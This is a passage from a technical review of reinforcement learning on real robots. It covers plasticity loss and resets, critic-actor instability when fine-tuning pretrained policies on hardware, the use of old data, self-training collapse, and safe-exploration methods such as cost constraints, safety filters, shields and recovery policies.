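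Dohare and colleagues proposed making the optimiser's two running averages adapt at the same speed, but in Slippery Ant this only delayed the collapse. Ellis and colleagues found no improvement from the change, though they trained for standard lengths and it is meant for long runs. They also left continuous control to future work. Moalla and colleagues found that using equal speeds, or erasing the averages after each batch, improved the features on Atari but did not prevent collapse. Optimiser changes are easy to try, but an engineer shouldn't rely on them alone for a long run.

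### What happens just after a reset

A full reset gives the actor and critic new random weights and keeps the replay buffer, from which they relearn. This is meant to remove a bias toward early data, which the networks have trained on more often than recent data. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, examined how the controller performs while it relearns. On a simulated running humanoid, the return fell to its starting level immediately after each reset. In tasks where a robot had to avoid hazards, safety violations rose sharply because the reset had erased what the robot had learned about danger.

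When a controller is in service, resetting its network causes the performance collapse that the reset is meant to prevent, although the agent usually recovers. The problem is worse with PPO because it learns on-policy and has no replay buffer to relearn from.

Kim and colleagues reduced the drop by training two agents on one buffer and resetting them in turn. In each state, both agents propose an action, and the critic that has gone longest without a reset rates the proposals. The program usually takes the higher-rated one, so a newly reset agent has little control at first and gains more as it improves. When the program favored the higher-rated action strongly enough, the drops on the humanoid almost disappeared. In the hazard tasks, where the choice also depended on predicted danger, this method earned higher returns than ordinary resets, with far fewer violations.

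The arrangement still depends on the older critic, which may overestimate the value of unusual actions proposed by a newly reset actor. All the tests were in simulation, where an occasional wrong action does no damage. On a real machine, the working policy should stay in control while the reset network relearns from the buffer. The new policy then needs a supervised trial, as any passive agent does.

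Resetting only some layers preserves more of what the network has learned, but the evidence for partial resets is mixed. In the maze-like tasks that Kim and colleagues tested, resetting the last two layers was slightly better than a full reset on easy tasks, but worse and less stable on tasks that needed a lot of exploration.

### How soon a robot would be affected

None of these studies tracked plasticity loss during learning on a physical robot. The simulated robots whose performance collapsed under PPO trained for up to 5 million steps, which would take almost three days at 20 steps a second. The A1 needed fewer than 20,000 steps to learn to walk, and a gradual loss of features is unlikely to be the main danger in a run that short.

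The gap looks smaller when measured in updates. With 20 critic updates per step, the A1's critic received almost 400,000, about half as many as the PPO networks received in 5 million steps with ten passes per batch. Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that plasticity fell most early in training, at least on their harder tasks with noisy sensors. A short run that reuses its data heavily should therefore include checks on the critic's values, and layer normalisation is a sensible precaution. Periodic resets make little sense in such a run. Kim and colleagues reset each agent after 400,000 updates, and on the A1 that reset would have come just as the robot had learned to walk.

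A controller that keeps learning in service passes 5 million steps within three days and 12 million within a week, so its operator should measure capacity loss at regular intervals. The operator can postpone the loss by making fewer updates per step.

A short run on hardware may also start with a network that has already trained for a long time. The policies for the Franka arm had trained for about 490 million simulated steps before the joint locked. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated four-legged robot pretrained with PPO could still adapt to a disabled leg, a slippery floor and shifted goals. It learned from each new step once and then discarded it, and adapting raised its success rate by up to 90%. An optimiser that limits the step size made learning more stable, and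 layer normalisation and the replacement of little-used neurons could speed up recovery.

On object-handling tasks, however, performance declined over time and the robot recovered less fully from harder changes. The comparison with PPO also used each method's best success rate during training, which hides any later decline. An engineer who plans to continue training a simulated policy on a robot should measure its capacity loss first, because replacing the network at that stage takes only computing time.

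## Moving a pretrained policy onto the real machine

Even a network that can still learn may get worse as soon as it starts learning on hardware. Suppose an engineer trains an actor and a critic in simulation, then continues training both on the real robot. The engineer can see flaws in the actor right away, because the robot drops the cube or misses the parking space, but flaws in the critic stay hidden until training resumes and the critic's errors start to change what the actor does.

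The same problem arises when a policy trained on recorded data, such as demonstrations, starts learning on the robot, a step researchers call *offline-to-online* learning. In both cases, the data change abruptly when the robot starts to move, rather than a little with each update as in ordinary training.

### The downward spiral

As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, studied this problem on three machines, one of them a remote-controlled race car that had to park at a marked spot as quickly as possible. Their simulator modelled drifting poorly, so a policy that parked well in simulation often overshot the goal on the real floor. Further training can then make such a policy worse:

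1. The critic learned its values in the simulator, so it still gives high values to actions that fail on the real car.
2. The actor shifts toward the actions with the highest values, which include the most overrated ones.
3. The changed policy takes the car into skids and positions that were rare in simulation, where the critic's estimates are even less accurate.
4. Those episodes enter the replay buffer, and the next updates start from a worse policy and less familiar data.

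Researchers call this loop the *downward spiral*. In a simulated car, As and colleagues reproduced it by changing the physics slightly between pretraining and later learning. After each episode, they compared the critic's predictions with the returns the car earned. With standard SAC, overestimates spread through the new data as the return fell. With the precautions described below, most errors stayed near zero.

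The critic's values can also start too low. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examines critics trained on recorded data with *conservative* methods, which are designed to give low values to actions missing from the recordings. For example, the robot may reach a new state where its next action is worth 40, but the critic gives it a value of 5 because the recordings contain nothing like it. Bootstrapping then passes the low value back along the trajectory, until the critic undervalues behaviour that works.

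On a simulated kitchen task, two conservative algorithms dropped to a success rate of almost zero when they continued training without the recordings, and never recovered. A third, designed for this kind of transition, recovered but did not improve much on its starting level. The policies that failed had lost what they learned in pretraining by the time the critic's values returned to normal.

### Giving the critic time to catch up

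As and colleagues explain the spiral as a race between two learners, in which the critic has to adapt before the actor uses it. If the policy and the contents of the replay buffer stayed fixed, the critic's weights would settle at an *equilibrium*, where further training no longer changes them on average. On a real robot this equilibrium keeps moving:

1. A new episode changes the mix of data in the buffer, which moves the equilibrium. The distance from the critic's current weights to the new equilibrium is the tracking error, e.
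2. Each critic update reduces the error to at most a fraction q of its previous size. After M updates, at most q^M × e remains.
3. The actor then takes one step, whose size depends on its learning rate β. The remaining critic error pushes this step away from the one that a settled critic would have produced.
4. The changed actor moves the equilibrium again, and the next episode's data move it further.

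The third step leads to the bound

distortion of the actor's step ≤ β × c × q^M × e

where c measures how strongly the actor's gradient depends on the critic's weights. If q is 0.9, 90% of the critic's error remains after one update, 59% after five, 35% after ten and 12% after 20. An actor that waits for 20 critic updates therefore inherits about a seventh as much of the error as one that moves after every update.

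A lower learning rate for the actor also shrinks the bound, but it shrinks the useful part of the step in the same proportion as the distortion, so the direction of the step is no better. It still helps because a wrong step does less harm before new data can correct the critic.

The argument holds only near the equilibrium, and it assumes that q is below 1. In the earlier two-state example, each update on the first transition alone multiplied the error by 1.098. Twenty such updates would make the error 6.5 times as large, so extra critic updates help only if the buffer contains the data that correct the error. The value of q also depends on the part of the critic that adapts most slowly. If q is 0.999, 98% of the error can remain after 20 updates.

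### More than 100 training runs on three robots

The hardware experiments used SAC on the race car, a Franka Panda robot arm and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The arm had to find a cube in a small greyscale camera image, grasp it and lift it to a target. The Go1 had to follow commands for speed and turning. In all, As and colleagues made more than 100 training runs, with three random seeds for each setting.

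All three pretrained policies solved their tasks in simulation but did worse on the real machine. The arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, because the gripper's contact with the cube and the camera images both differed from the simulation. Policies trained with PPO also lost performance, so the drop was not specific to SAC. On the Go1, however, the researchers deliberately made the transfer harder by limiting the commands the policy practised in simulation. With a wider range of commands, the policy transferred well without further learning.

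They then removed the precautions one by one. In a *warm start*, the pretrained policy first runs on the real robot without updates and fills the buffer with the data it collects.

| | Franka arm | Unitree Go1 | Race car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 250 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Length of warm start | 5,000 steps (20 episodes) | 5,000 steps (5 episodes) | 1,250 steps (5 episodes) |
| Learning without a warm start | Succeeded | Clear drop in return | Clear drop in return |
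| Actor updated after every critic update | Failed to improve | Failed to improve | Failed to improve |
| Reusing data from earlier real runs | Improved learning | Improved learning | Improved learning |

Changing the actor's updates had the most consistent effect. The stable version updated the actor once per 20 critic updates, with a learning rate of 0.00001. The comparison version updated it after every critic update, with the same learning rate as the critic. Both versions had a warm start, but the comparison version failed on all three robots (an arm, a legged robot and a car). Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the effect's size, but failure on all three robots is unlikely to be chance.

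The hardware comparison changed the actor's update frequency and the learning rate together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In simulation, As and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 as they increased the number of critic updates per actor update from 1 to 20. An actor that takes a twentieth as many steps, each a thirtieth as large, can move only about 1/600 as far in the same period. Part of the stability may come from the policy barely changing while the critic is wrong. But the stable policies did improve, and the arm reached almost perfect success after about ten minutes, including resets.

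The simulated tests also covered a humanoid on a slippery floor and an arm that had to pick up a soft ball instead of a cube. Stability improved on every robot as the actor's updates became less frequent and smaller. TD3 showed the same pattern, and its usual delay of two critic updates was too short after an abrupt change in the physics.

The warm start mattered less for the arm than for the other two machines. The experiments do not establish why, but possibly a failed grasp leaves the arm in a familiar position, whereas a stumble or a skid quickly leads to states the critic was not trained on. An engineer cannot count on the warm start mattering less in advance, and skipping it saves little time, since 5,000 steps take just over four minutes at 20 steps a second.

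All these runs were short, and a person reset the robot after each episode and stood by for safety. The results do not show whether the same settings would work for a controller that learns for weeks, or for one that has to recover from failures by itself. The networks trained between episodes, with 1,250 critic updates and about 62 actor updates each time. A policy made worse by these updates therefore controlled the robot for a whole episode, about four seconds on the car.

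### Whether to keep the old data

Old data can stabilise the critic by slowing changes in the replay buffer. In work by As and colleagues, old data made up half of each training batch at first, and that share was then reduced to zero. One set of experiments trained each real robot four times. The first run learned only from its own data, and each later run also used the buffers saved from the earlier ones. Learning became faster and more robust as the data accumulated. Labs should therefore save the replay buffer of every run, including runs with poor settings.

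In other experiments the old data came from the simulator, and their share fell from half to zero over five episodes. This also made learning faster and more stable, even without a warm start. Training must eventually stop using simulator data because they record the wrong physics. If an action is worth 80 in the simulator and 20 on the robot, a critic trained equally often on both will settle near 50. On the arm and the car, starting with a larger share of new data improved performance but made training less stable.

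Zhou and colleagues argue for discarding old data altogether. Their method runs the pretrained policy for 5,000 steps without updates, then trains with an ordinary off-policy algorithm on new data only. In simulation, it usually learned faster and reached a higher level of performance than methods that kept the old data. Its performance still dipped at the start but recovered quickly.

On a real Franka arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame, the pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of fine-tuning, including 11 for the warm start, it succeeded in all 20. A rival method that kept the old data succeeded in none of its 20 attempts after 50 minutes. This is good evidence for the warm start but weak evidence against keeping old data, because the rival method started from random weights.

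Whether to stay close to the pretrained policy or keep training on the data it learned from depends partly on which has the higher average return. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 63 simulated settings, with ten seeds each. The policy was clearly better in 32 settings, and methods that stayed close to it did better in 24 of those. The data were clearly better in 23, and methods that kept training on them did better in 19. Only three of the 63 results clearly went against the rule.

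Measurements of the critic suggest why. In a representative case with a weak policy, training without the old data raised the critic's error on that data above 1,000, and its values diverged. With a strong policy, the error peaked near 100 and the values did not diverge. The critic fitted the new data well in both cases, so an engineer who watches only the error on new data would miss the problem.

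Li and colleagues' rule applies when the recordings come from the machine that will continue to learn. It does not transfer directly to simulator data, because a high return in the simulator may be impossible on the robot. For simulator data, a gradual reduction is better supported.

Old data matter most when the robot must keep skills it no longer practises. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a pretrained robot policy learned to turn off a stove without any further data from 16 earlier tasks. Average success on the earlier tasks fell from 89% to 21% with one training method and from 88% to 34% with another. Testing only the stove task would not have revealed this decline, because success there reached 99% to 100%.

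### Holding on to the pretrained policy

An engineer can also add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy. Unlike PPO's trust region, it limits the total drift from many small updates. When *XQCfD* (2026) removed such a penalty, the policy lost everything it had learned in 6 of 11 environments and did not recover. In the other 5, the pretrained policy rarely succeeded, so there was little performance to lose. A strong penalty for leaving a weak policy mainly slows improvement, so the penalty should be stronger when the pretrained policy is good.

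Many recent robot policies start as *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually learn from demonstrations, so their critic has to be trained separately. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) collects a small batch of episodes with the pretrained policy and trains the critic on these and the demonstrations together before online learning begins. Without this stage, success in simulation dropped immediately, and the robot needed 28,000 steps instead of 18,000 to reach 80% success on a block-stacking task.

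On six real tasks with a Franka arm, average success rose from 48% before online learning to 98% after it. Preparing the critic helped in the simulated comparison. However, the tests on the arm compared the complete method with imitation of demonstrations, so they cannot show how much the preparation contributed there.

The actor does not always have to stay frozen during this stage. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts with an untrained critic and warms it up for only 0.5% of the training steps. In simulation, letting the new critic influence the actor during the warm-up generally improved later learning, most clearly on harder tasks with several cubes. The actor continued to imitate recorded actions, which limited how far a bad critic could move it. Without a constraint like this, freezing the actor is the safer choice on hardware.

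### An order of work

The following procedure combines the precautions of As and colleagues with the warning signs that they, Zhou and colleagues, and Li and colleagues observed.

1. **Pretrain with varied physics.** As and colleagues trained the Go1 in 128 simulated environments with randomly varied physics, and then in 8,192. Both policies did equally well in simulation, but the one from 128 was less stable on the robot and earned much less reward. If the first real episodes look like that, improve the simulation before starting to learn on hardware.
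2. **Save everything that training needs.** This includes the actor, the critic, its target network, the optimiser's running averages and the replay buffer. If the return drops immediately after a restart with unchanged data, a missing or reset component may be the cause.
3. **Run the policy without updates.** Use about 5,000 steps as a starting value. Then compare the critic's predictions with the discounted returns that the robot earned. If most predictions are too high, the actor will probably chase overrated actions. If most are too low, the critic may talk the policy out of behaviour that works.
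4. **Train the critic on old and new data.** Begin with half of each batch from each source. Track the critic's error on both. A sharp rise on the old data, while the error on the new data stays small, is the sign that the critic is losing its earlier knowledge.
5. **Let the actor move slowly.** Start with one actor update per 20 critic updates and an actor learning rate of about 0.00001. If the return falls for several episodes while the predictions stay high, freeze the actor and let the critic catch up. If the predictions are accurate but the return does not change, the actor is probably too slow.
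6. **Phase out the simulator data.** If the return falls as their share shrinks, the real data are still too few or too similar, and the reduction should be slower. If the return stalls while their share is large, the wrong physics may be holding the critic back.

The numbers suit machines and tasks like those in the study. On a plant that responds much more slowly, 5,000 steps may take weeks, and an engineer would have to choose the length of the warm start by how many different situations it covers.

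### Collapse of policies trained on their own attempts

Some methods avoid the actor's dependence on a critic by having the robot imitate its own better attempts, but they can still collapse. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started with policies for two-armed robots that had learned from demonstrations, and trained them further to avoid unsafe contact, such as poking a bottle with the gripper. These were *diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and remove it in steps to produce a movement. The further training had no access to the demonstrations and gave no reward for completing the task.

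Three methods that learned from the policy's own attempts did moderately well at first and then declined in simulation, in some cases to almost no successes:

- advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates all recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage
- rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which imitates only the attempts that pass a filter
- Q-score matching (QSM), which moves the policy along the gradient of an action's estimated value

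Smoother updates and a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy did not prevent the collapse.

Wu and colleagues blame noisy advantages for the failure of AWR and RFT. In their version of AWR, an action with advantage A gets the weight e^(A/0.05), up to a limit of 20, which an advantage of only 0.15 reaches. If five of 100 samples reach the limit by luck and the other 95 have a weight of 1, the five supply just over half of the training signal. The next policy imitates this small selection and produces less varied attempts, which leaves even less to select from in the following round.

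The missing task reward makes this worse, because a robot that touches nothing is perfectly safe. The policies drifted toward safe but useless behaviour, and no reward corrected the drift. This explanation fits AWR better than RFT because, as described, RFT imitated only attempts that were both safe and successful, and it still declined. Selecting successful attempts is evidently not enough to keep a policy varied.

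Another imitation method did not collapse, because an outside teacher finished each attempt. The teacher combined the original policy with direct information about which movements would lower the safety cost. Average success over four tasks rose from 58% to 72%, so fresh examples from a source other than the current policy can prevent the collapse.

Wu and colleagues' method, PACT, reached 86% on those tasks. It also uses the gradient of the safety cost, but it increases the weight of the safety rules in small equal steps. According to their theory, the distance the policy can move in each round is at most proportional to that increase. When they applied the full weight at once, PACT collapsed like the others. On a real robot, the complete method raised the share of safe trials by 36 percentage points across four tasks. They reported the collapses only in simulation, so the robot tests do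 not show how often self-training would fail on hardware.

### Starting each round from the same model

A collapse over several rounds requires each round to inherit the damage of the previous one. An engineer can interrupt this by keeping the data but discarding the latest weights. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, did this with a large robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. For each task, they repeated three steps:

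1. The latest policy attempts the task on real robots. People label each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function, which predicts how many steps remain until success, trains on all the data collected for the task so far. It starts from its original pretrained weights.
3. The policy also starts from its original pretrained weights and trains on all the data. An extra input tells it whether each recorded action had a high or low advantage, and on the robot this input always requests a high one.

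A bad round therefore adds bad episodes to the dataset but does not damage the weights that the next round starts from. Even those episodes are useful, since the policy learns to associate them with a low advantage. The value function learns from complete recorded outcomes, so it does not bootstrap from its own estimates for untried actions. Amin and colleagues found that restarting helped avoid drift over several rounds, but they note that continuing from the latest model might also work.

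In a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts per round without human corrections. After two rounds they folded about 50% more items an hour. In a test on assembling cardboard boxes, they made 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with corrections per round. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its original level after the second. The success rate improved in both rounds, so the early drop came from slower work, not more failures. Throughput after one round would have been a poor basis for rejecting the method.

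AWR did not collapse when Amin and colleagues trained it on the same folding data. It reached a reasonable success rate, but its movements were slow. These data included demonstrations, task outcomes and attempts by better policies, none of which AWR had in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The contrast suggests that the source of the data matters at least as much as the algorithm. PPO also stayed stable on these data, but only with a very tight limit on each update, and it did not perform well.

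Restarting takes extra computing time, because each round retrains a large model on a growing dataset. The policy also stays fixed while the robots collect hundreds of attempts, so restarting suits controllers that are retrained periodically better than those that must adapt within minutes.

In *Learning to Fold*, Larchenko (2026) used a looser version in a clothes-folding competition, restarting training from a checkpoint several days old and continuing on everything the robots had collected since, including data from the newer policies. Larchenko did this three times in the simulated round and once before the real-world final, and found that it reliably moved the policy off plateaus. The entry placed first of 62 teams in simulation and second on the real robot, but it also involved many other changes, so the placings do not show how much the restarts helped.

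## Limiting harm while the agent explores

Warm-starting the agent and updating the actor slowly make a collapse on the real machine less likely, but neither prevents the robot from trying a dangerous action. To reduce that risk, engineers can add a constraint to the training objective, a filter that corrects actions, or a second policy that takes over near danger. All of these change the data that the agent learns from, so they can also make learning less stable.

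### Three aims that need separate tests

"Safe reinforcement learning" can refer to work on preventing learning from collapsing, reducing accidents during training, or making the finished policy safe in service. A method can achieve one of these goals without achieving the others.

A policy trained in simulation can crash thousands of times during training and still be safe once it is frozen. An agent can also learn smoothly and without accidents because a filter keeps correcting it, then crash once the filter is off. In one test in *SafeExplorer*, training collapsed on a simulated half-cheetah, and nine of ten runs ended with a negative return. A collapsed policy there barely moves, so it rarely falls and would look safe if judged only by its fall count.

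An engineer should therefore record the return during training, the accidents during training, and the accidents of the finished policy under service conditions.

### Constraints on expected cost

The least demanding approach adds a second score to the reward. Each step has a *cost*, for example 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and the training program looks for a policy that solves

maximise J(π)  subject to  J_C(π) ≤ d

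J is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of an episode, and d is the limit on J_C. If d is 0.05, the policy may fall at most once in 20 episodes on average.

The usual method turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. The program alternates between two updates. It improves the policy on J − λJ_C, and then it changes the weight:

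λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

This adjustment tends to oscillate. Suppose a policy has one parameter, a speed v, and each unit of speed adds 1 to both the return and the cost. The limit is 2. After each batch, the program changes v by 0.1 × (1 − λ) and then λ by 0.1 × (v − 2). Training starts at v = 2 and λ = 0, so at first nothing discourages more speed:

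| Batches | Speed, and therefore cost | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 31 | 2 | 2 |
| 47 | 1 | 1 |
| 63 | 2 | 0 |

λ keeps rising until the cost returns to its limit after 31 batches, and by then λ is twice as large as it should be. The robot then becomes needlessly slow until λ has fallen again. The average cost over a full cycle equals the limit, but the robot exceeds the limit half the time, by up to 50%.

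The oscillation occurs because λ adds up past violations and responds too late to the present one. In most real tasks, extra speed brings less and less reward, which damps the oscillation. Noisy or delayed cost measurements make it worse. PID-Lagrangian methods, named after the standard industrial controller, also respond to the current violation and to how fast it is changing. If the program in the example adds the current violation to λ, the cost peaks at about 2.55 instead of 3 and then settles close to 2.

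*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) recalculates the trade-off between return and cost at every update. It estimates how a small change in the policy would affect both, then takes the step within a trust region that has the largest predicted gain in return while keeping the predicted cost under the limit. If no such step exists, it takes one that reduces the cost. Its theory bounds how far the cost can exceed the limit after an update, but the bound is very loose. With a KL limit of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is about 1,400 times the largest expected cost advantage in any state.

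Either method requires only a cost signal and a limit, not a model of the plant. However, the constraint applies to the average cost, so it doesn't rule out individual accidents. The agent also has to fall before it can learn how much cost a fall incurs.

*SafeExplorer* compares both methods with plain PPO on simulated robots, using default settings and a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. The half-cheetah, which stays upright easily, fell an average of 17 times per training run with CPO, 9 times with PPO plus a multiplier, and 3,899 times with plain PPO. On the four-legged Go1, CPO ended at 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times the limit. The robot fell more than twice as often with CPO as with plain PPO and earned about a tenth of the reward.

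### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action before it reaches the motors. One common design uses a *control barrier function* h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If the proposed action breaks the rule, the filter applies the nearest action that satisfies it.

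For a robot driving toward a wall, h can be the remaining distance minus a safety margin. At speed u, h shrinks at the rate u, so the rule becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second and h = 0.5 metres, the highest permitted speed is 1.0 metres per second. If the agent proposes 1.5 metres per second, the filter applies 1.0. When h falls to 0.25 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres per second.

The engineer must know how actions change h and must measure the state accurately. If the rule then holds at every moment, a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it. But the rule can become impossible to satisfy. A heavy robot that can brake at no more than 0.8 metres per second squared needs 0.625 metres to stop from 1.0 metres per second, so it will hit the boundary even though the filter allowed its speed.

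*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) uses a safety filter that checks whether a walking robot could still stop. The filter predicts a stopping manoeuvre and tests the clearance along 120 laser directions at 20 future moments, which gives 2,400 conditions. It combines these with the other safety conditions into one number, using a smooth approximation of the minimum that never exceeds the true minimum. A short formula then gives the corrected command. The calculation took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 31 milliseconds when a solver handled all the conditions separately.

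*Shields* do the same job where states and actions are discrete. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025), a shield requires a model that lists every state an action could lead to, a fallback controller, and a set of states from which that controller can always stay safe. The shield allows a proposed action if every possible result lies in this set. Otherwise the fallback controller acts. A robot that starts inside the set can therefore never violate the safety rule, provided the model includes every possible result.

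A shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe set or get stuck there. Jin and colleagues reduce this problem by checking the plan several steps ahead. If the plan is unsafe, the program simulates the agent and the shield together and searches for a better safe route. In small grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path.

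### Filters that widen as the model improves

For a walking robot, an engineer may have neither a good barrier function nor a complete model. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train the filter as well. They start with a definition of failure and some recorded data, and repeat four steps:

1. Train an ensemble of models to predict the next state. Where the models disagree, their predictions are unreliable.
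2. Train a filter inside the ensemble. It earns 1 for each step in states that are both safe and well predicted, and a large penalty for leaving them. A further term favours filters that block fewer actions.
3. Train the control policy behind this filter and record what happens.
4. Add the new data and start again. The models now predict more states well, so the next filter can permit more.

This caused at least 100 times fewer failures than leading safe methods, and performed as well or better, on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated two-legged walker.

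The filter is designed to keep the robot safe over a limited time with high probability, as estimated by the learned models. If all the models make the same mistake, their predictions agree, and the filter will treat a dangerous state as familiar. The initial data also matter, because a filter that avoids uncertain states also avoids the data that would reduce the uncertainty, so the permitted region can grow only from its edges.

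### Recovery policies

A recovery policy takes full control from the agent only when the robot is close to danger, and keeps it for as long as necessary. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes tests on a real four-legged robot. The recovery policy took over when the body was too low or tilted too far. It handed control back once an approximate model of the robot predicted only safe states. The agent received a penalty each time it triggered a takeover.

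The robot learned an energy-saving gait and a narrow "catwalk" gait from scratch without falling. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, a task it had first practised in simulation. Use of the recovery policy dropped from 20% to nearly zero for the energy-saving gait, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% for two-leg balance, where the robot still depended heavily on it.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a learned model to decide when to override the policy. For each task, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes guiding a Franka arm through successful attempts, recoveries and deliberate failures. The model learned to predict whether the policy's next few steps would lead to a failure that needs human intervention, such as an object hitting a wall. If the predicted risk was too high, a recovery policy chose the action instead.

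Over three tasks with 50 training episodes each, this protection reduced the number of failing steps by 73.1% compared with the same training without it. The evidence for better final performance is weaker. The clearest lead was on pushing an object past a moving obstacle, where the average return was 25% higher after training but was already 22% higher before training. In simulation, the number of failed episodes fell by 43.6%, which still left between 879 and 3,393 per task over a million steps.

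Cost constraints can also work badly with a pretrained policy. On a simulated pushing task, training with CPO ended with a return of 156 and training with a Lagrange multiplier ended with 421, while the recovery method reached 4,594 from the same starting policy.

This approach requires a working recovery policy and a reliable rule for when to switch to it. The robot is safe only if recovery succeeds from every state where the switch happens. Yang had to adjust the switching conditions on the real robot, and the supporting theory did not account for errors in the model.

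### The agent proposes 1.5 and the filter applies 1.0

When a filter replaces an action, the agent is no longer learning purely from its own behaviour. Consider the robot near the wall again. Its policy draws speeds from a bell curve with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. It draws 1.5, the filter applies 1.0, and the result is good, with an advantage of +1. In a policy gradient update, the gradient for the mean is (a − 1.2)/0.2², where a is the action that gets the credit. With a step size of 0.01, the choice has these effects:

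| Action that gets the credit | Gradient | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, the proposed speed | +7.5 | 1.275 |
| 1.0, the applied speed | −5 | 1.15 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.2 |

Crediting the agent's proposed action, 1.5, is correct if the filter counts as part of the environment, because proposing 1.5 led to the good result. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore requires on-policy algorithms to store the proposed action, and *FAITH* (2026) trains PPO this way. *FAITH* also keeps the filter fixed during each policy update, because changing the filter would change the environment.

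The drawback is that different proposals can lead to the same action, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls *action aliasing*. Proposals of 1.1, 1.5 and 5 metres per second all make the robot drive at 1.0, so they all get the same reward. If reward increases with speed up to that limit, draws below 1.0 get less than the average reward, and training raises the mean. At a mean of 1.2, 16% of draws are below 1.0. At 1.6, only about 0.1% are, so the reward contains almost no information about the proposal, and the mean can drift. The robot behaves well with the filter, but without it would drive at the wall at 1.6 metres per second.

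Suppose a safety filter replaces a proposed action of 1.5 with 1.0. An off-policy learner can store 1.0 in its replay buffer like any other action and credit the outcome to it. But if the critic overrates 1.5, the filter blocks the trial that would correct the mistake. Cinun and Hu avoid part of this problem by passing the actor's proposals through the filter before the critic rates them.

In PPO, crediting the safe speed of 1.0 is riskier because the policy never drew that action. The update moves the mean toward the safe speed after a good result, but after a poor result with an advantage of −1, it raises the mean to 1.25, which makes later proposals less safe.

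The probability ratios can also become very large if the replacement is far from the actions the policy would take. If the replacement is 20 standard deviations from the policy's mean, moving the mean a fifth of a standard deviation toward it makes it more than 50 times as likely. The same shift toward an ordinary draw one standard deviation away makes that draw about 1.2 times as likely. In *SafeExplorer*, runs that trained on the recovery policy's actions without a correction reached a policy loss of about ten million, compared with 0.001 in corrected runs.

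Li and colleagues nevertheless trained PPO on recovery actions and saw no such collapse. They argue that this training helps if the recovery actions are usually better than the risky ones they replace. Their task and recovery policies may also have chosen fairly similar actions, since both had learned from demonstrations.

**Credit to neither.** Leaving the step out distorts the gradient here. The filter intervenes only when the draw is above 1.0, so the remaining steps include only the slower draws. Adding 1 to every advantage, like subtracting a baseline, should leave the average gradient unchanged. With the filtered steps missing, it lowers the gradient by 1.2, so even a slightly wrong baseline moves the policy.

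### A corrected gradient for recovery policies

Leaving steps out does work when the takeover depends only on the state. The agent's proposal then has no influence on what happens until it regains control. *SafeExplorer* proves that the correct gradient for the agent and recovery policy together is

∇J = E [ sum of ∇ log π(a|s) × G over the steps that the agent controls ]

This is the REINFORCE gradient with the recovery steps left out of the sum. G still includes the consequences of those steps for the earlier actions that made the recovery necessary. The proof doesn't cover the filter in the wall example, because whether that filter takes over depends on the proposed speed.

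The method gives the agent no reward during a successful recovery. If the recovery takes k steps, the state where it began is worth γ^k times the state where the agent regains control, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the starting state was worth 95% of the later one on the half-cheetah, where recoveries took about five steps, but only 20% on the Ant, where they averaged 159 steps. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to avoid states that need a long recovery.

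The table gives average falls per training run, over ten runs. The last column also counts the falls that occurred while the recovery policy itself was learning:

| Simulated robot | PPO | SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction with recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

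The Ant fell 17,723 times while learning to recover, about half as many times as it fell learning the entire task with PPO. If 40 training runs share one recovery policy, the reductions become 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold. A lab planning a single run on one robot would get a much smaller reduction than the headline figures, unless it can train the recovery policy in simulation. All these results come from simulation, and the main training runs alone would take 44 to 111 hours on real robots.

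The corrected gradient is also only part of the method. In one comparison on the half-cheetah, the variant that used it with an ordinary critic earned the lowest reward. On the Ant, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, the agent also had to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only those from successful recoveries. All ten runs reached the target reward with this addition, while no variant without it reached the target in more than two runs.

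### When the agent leans on its protection

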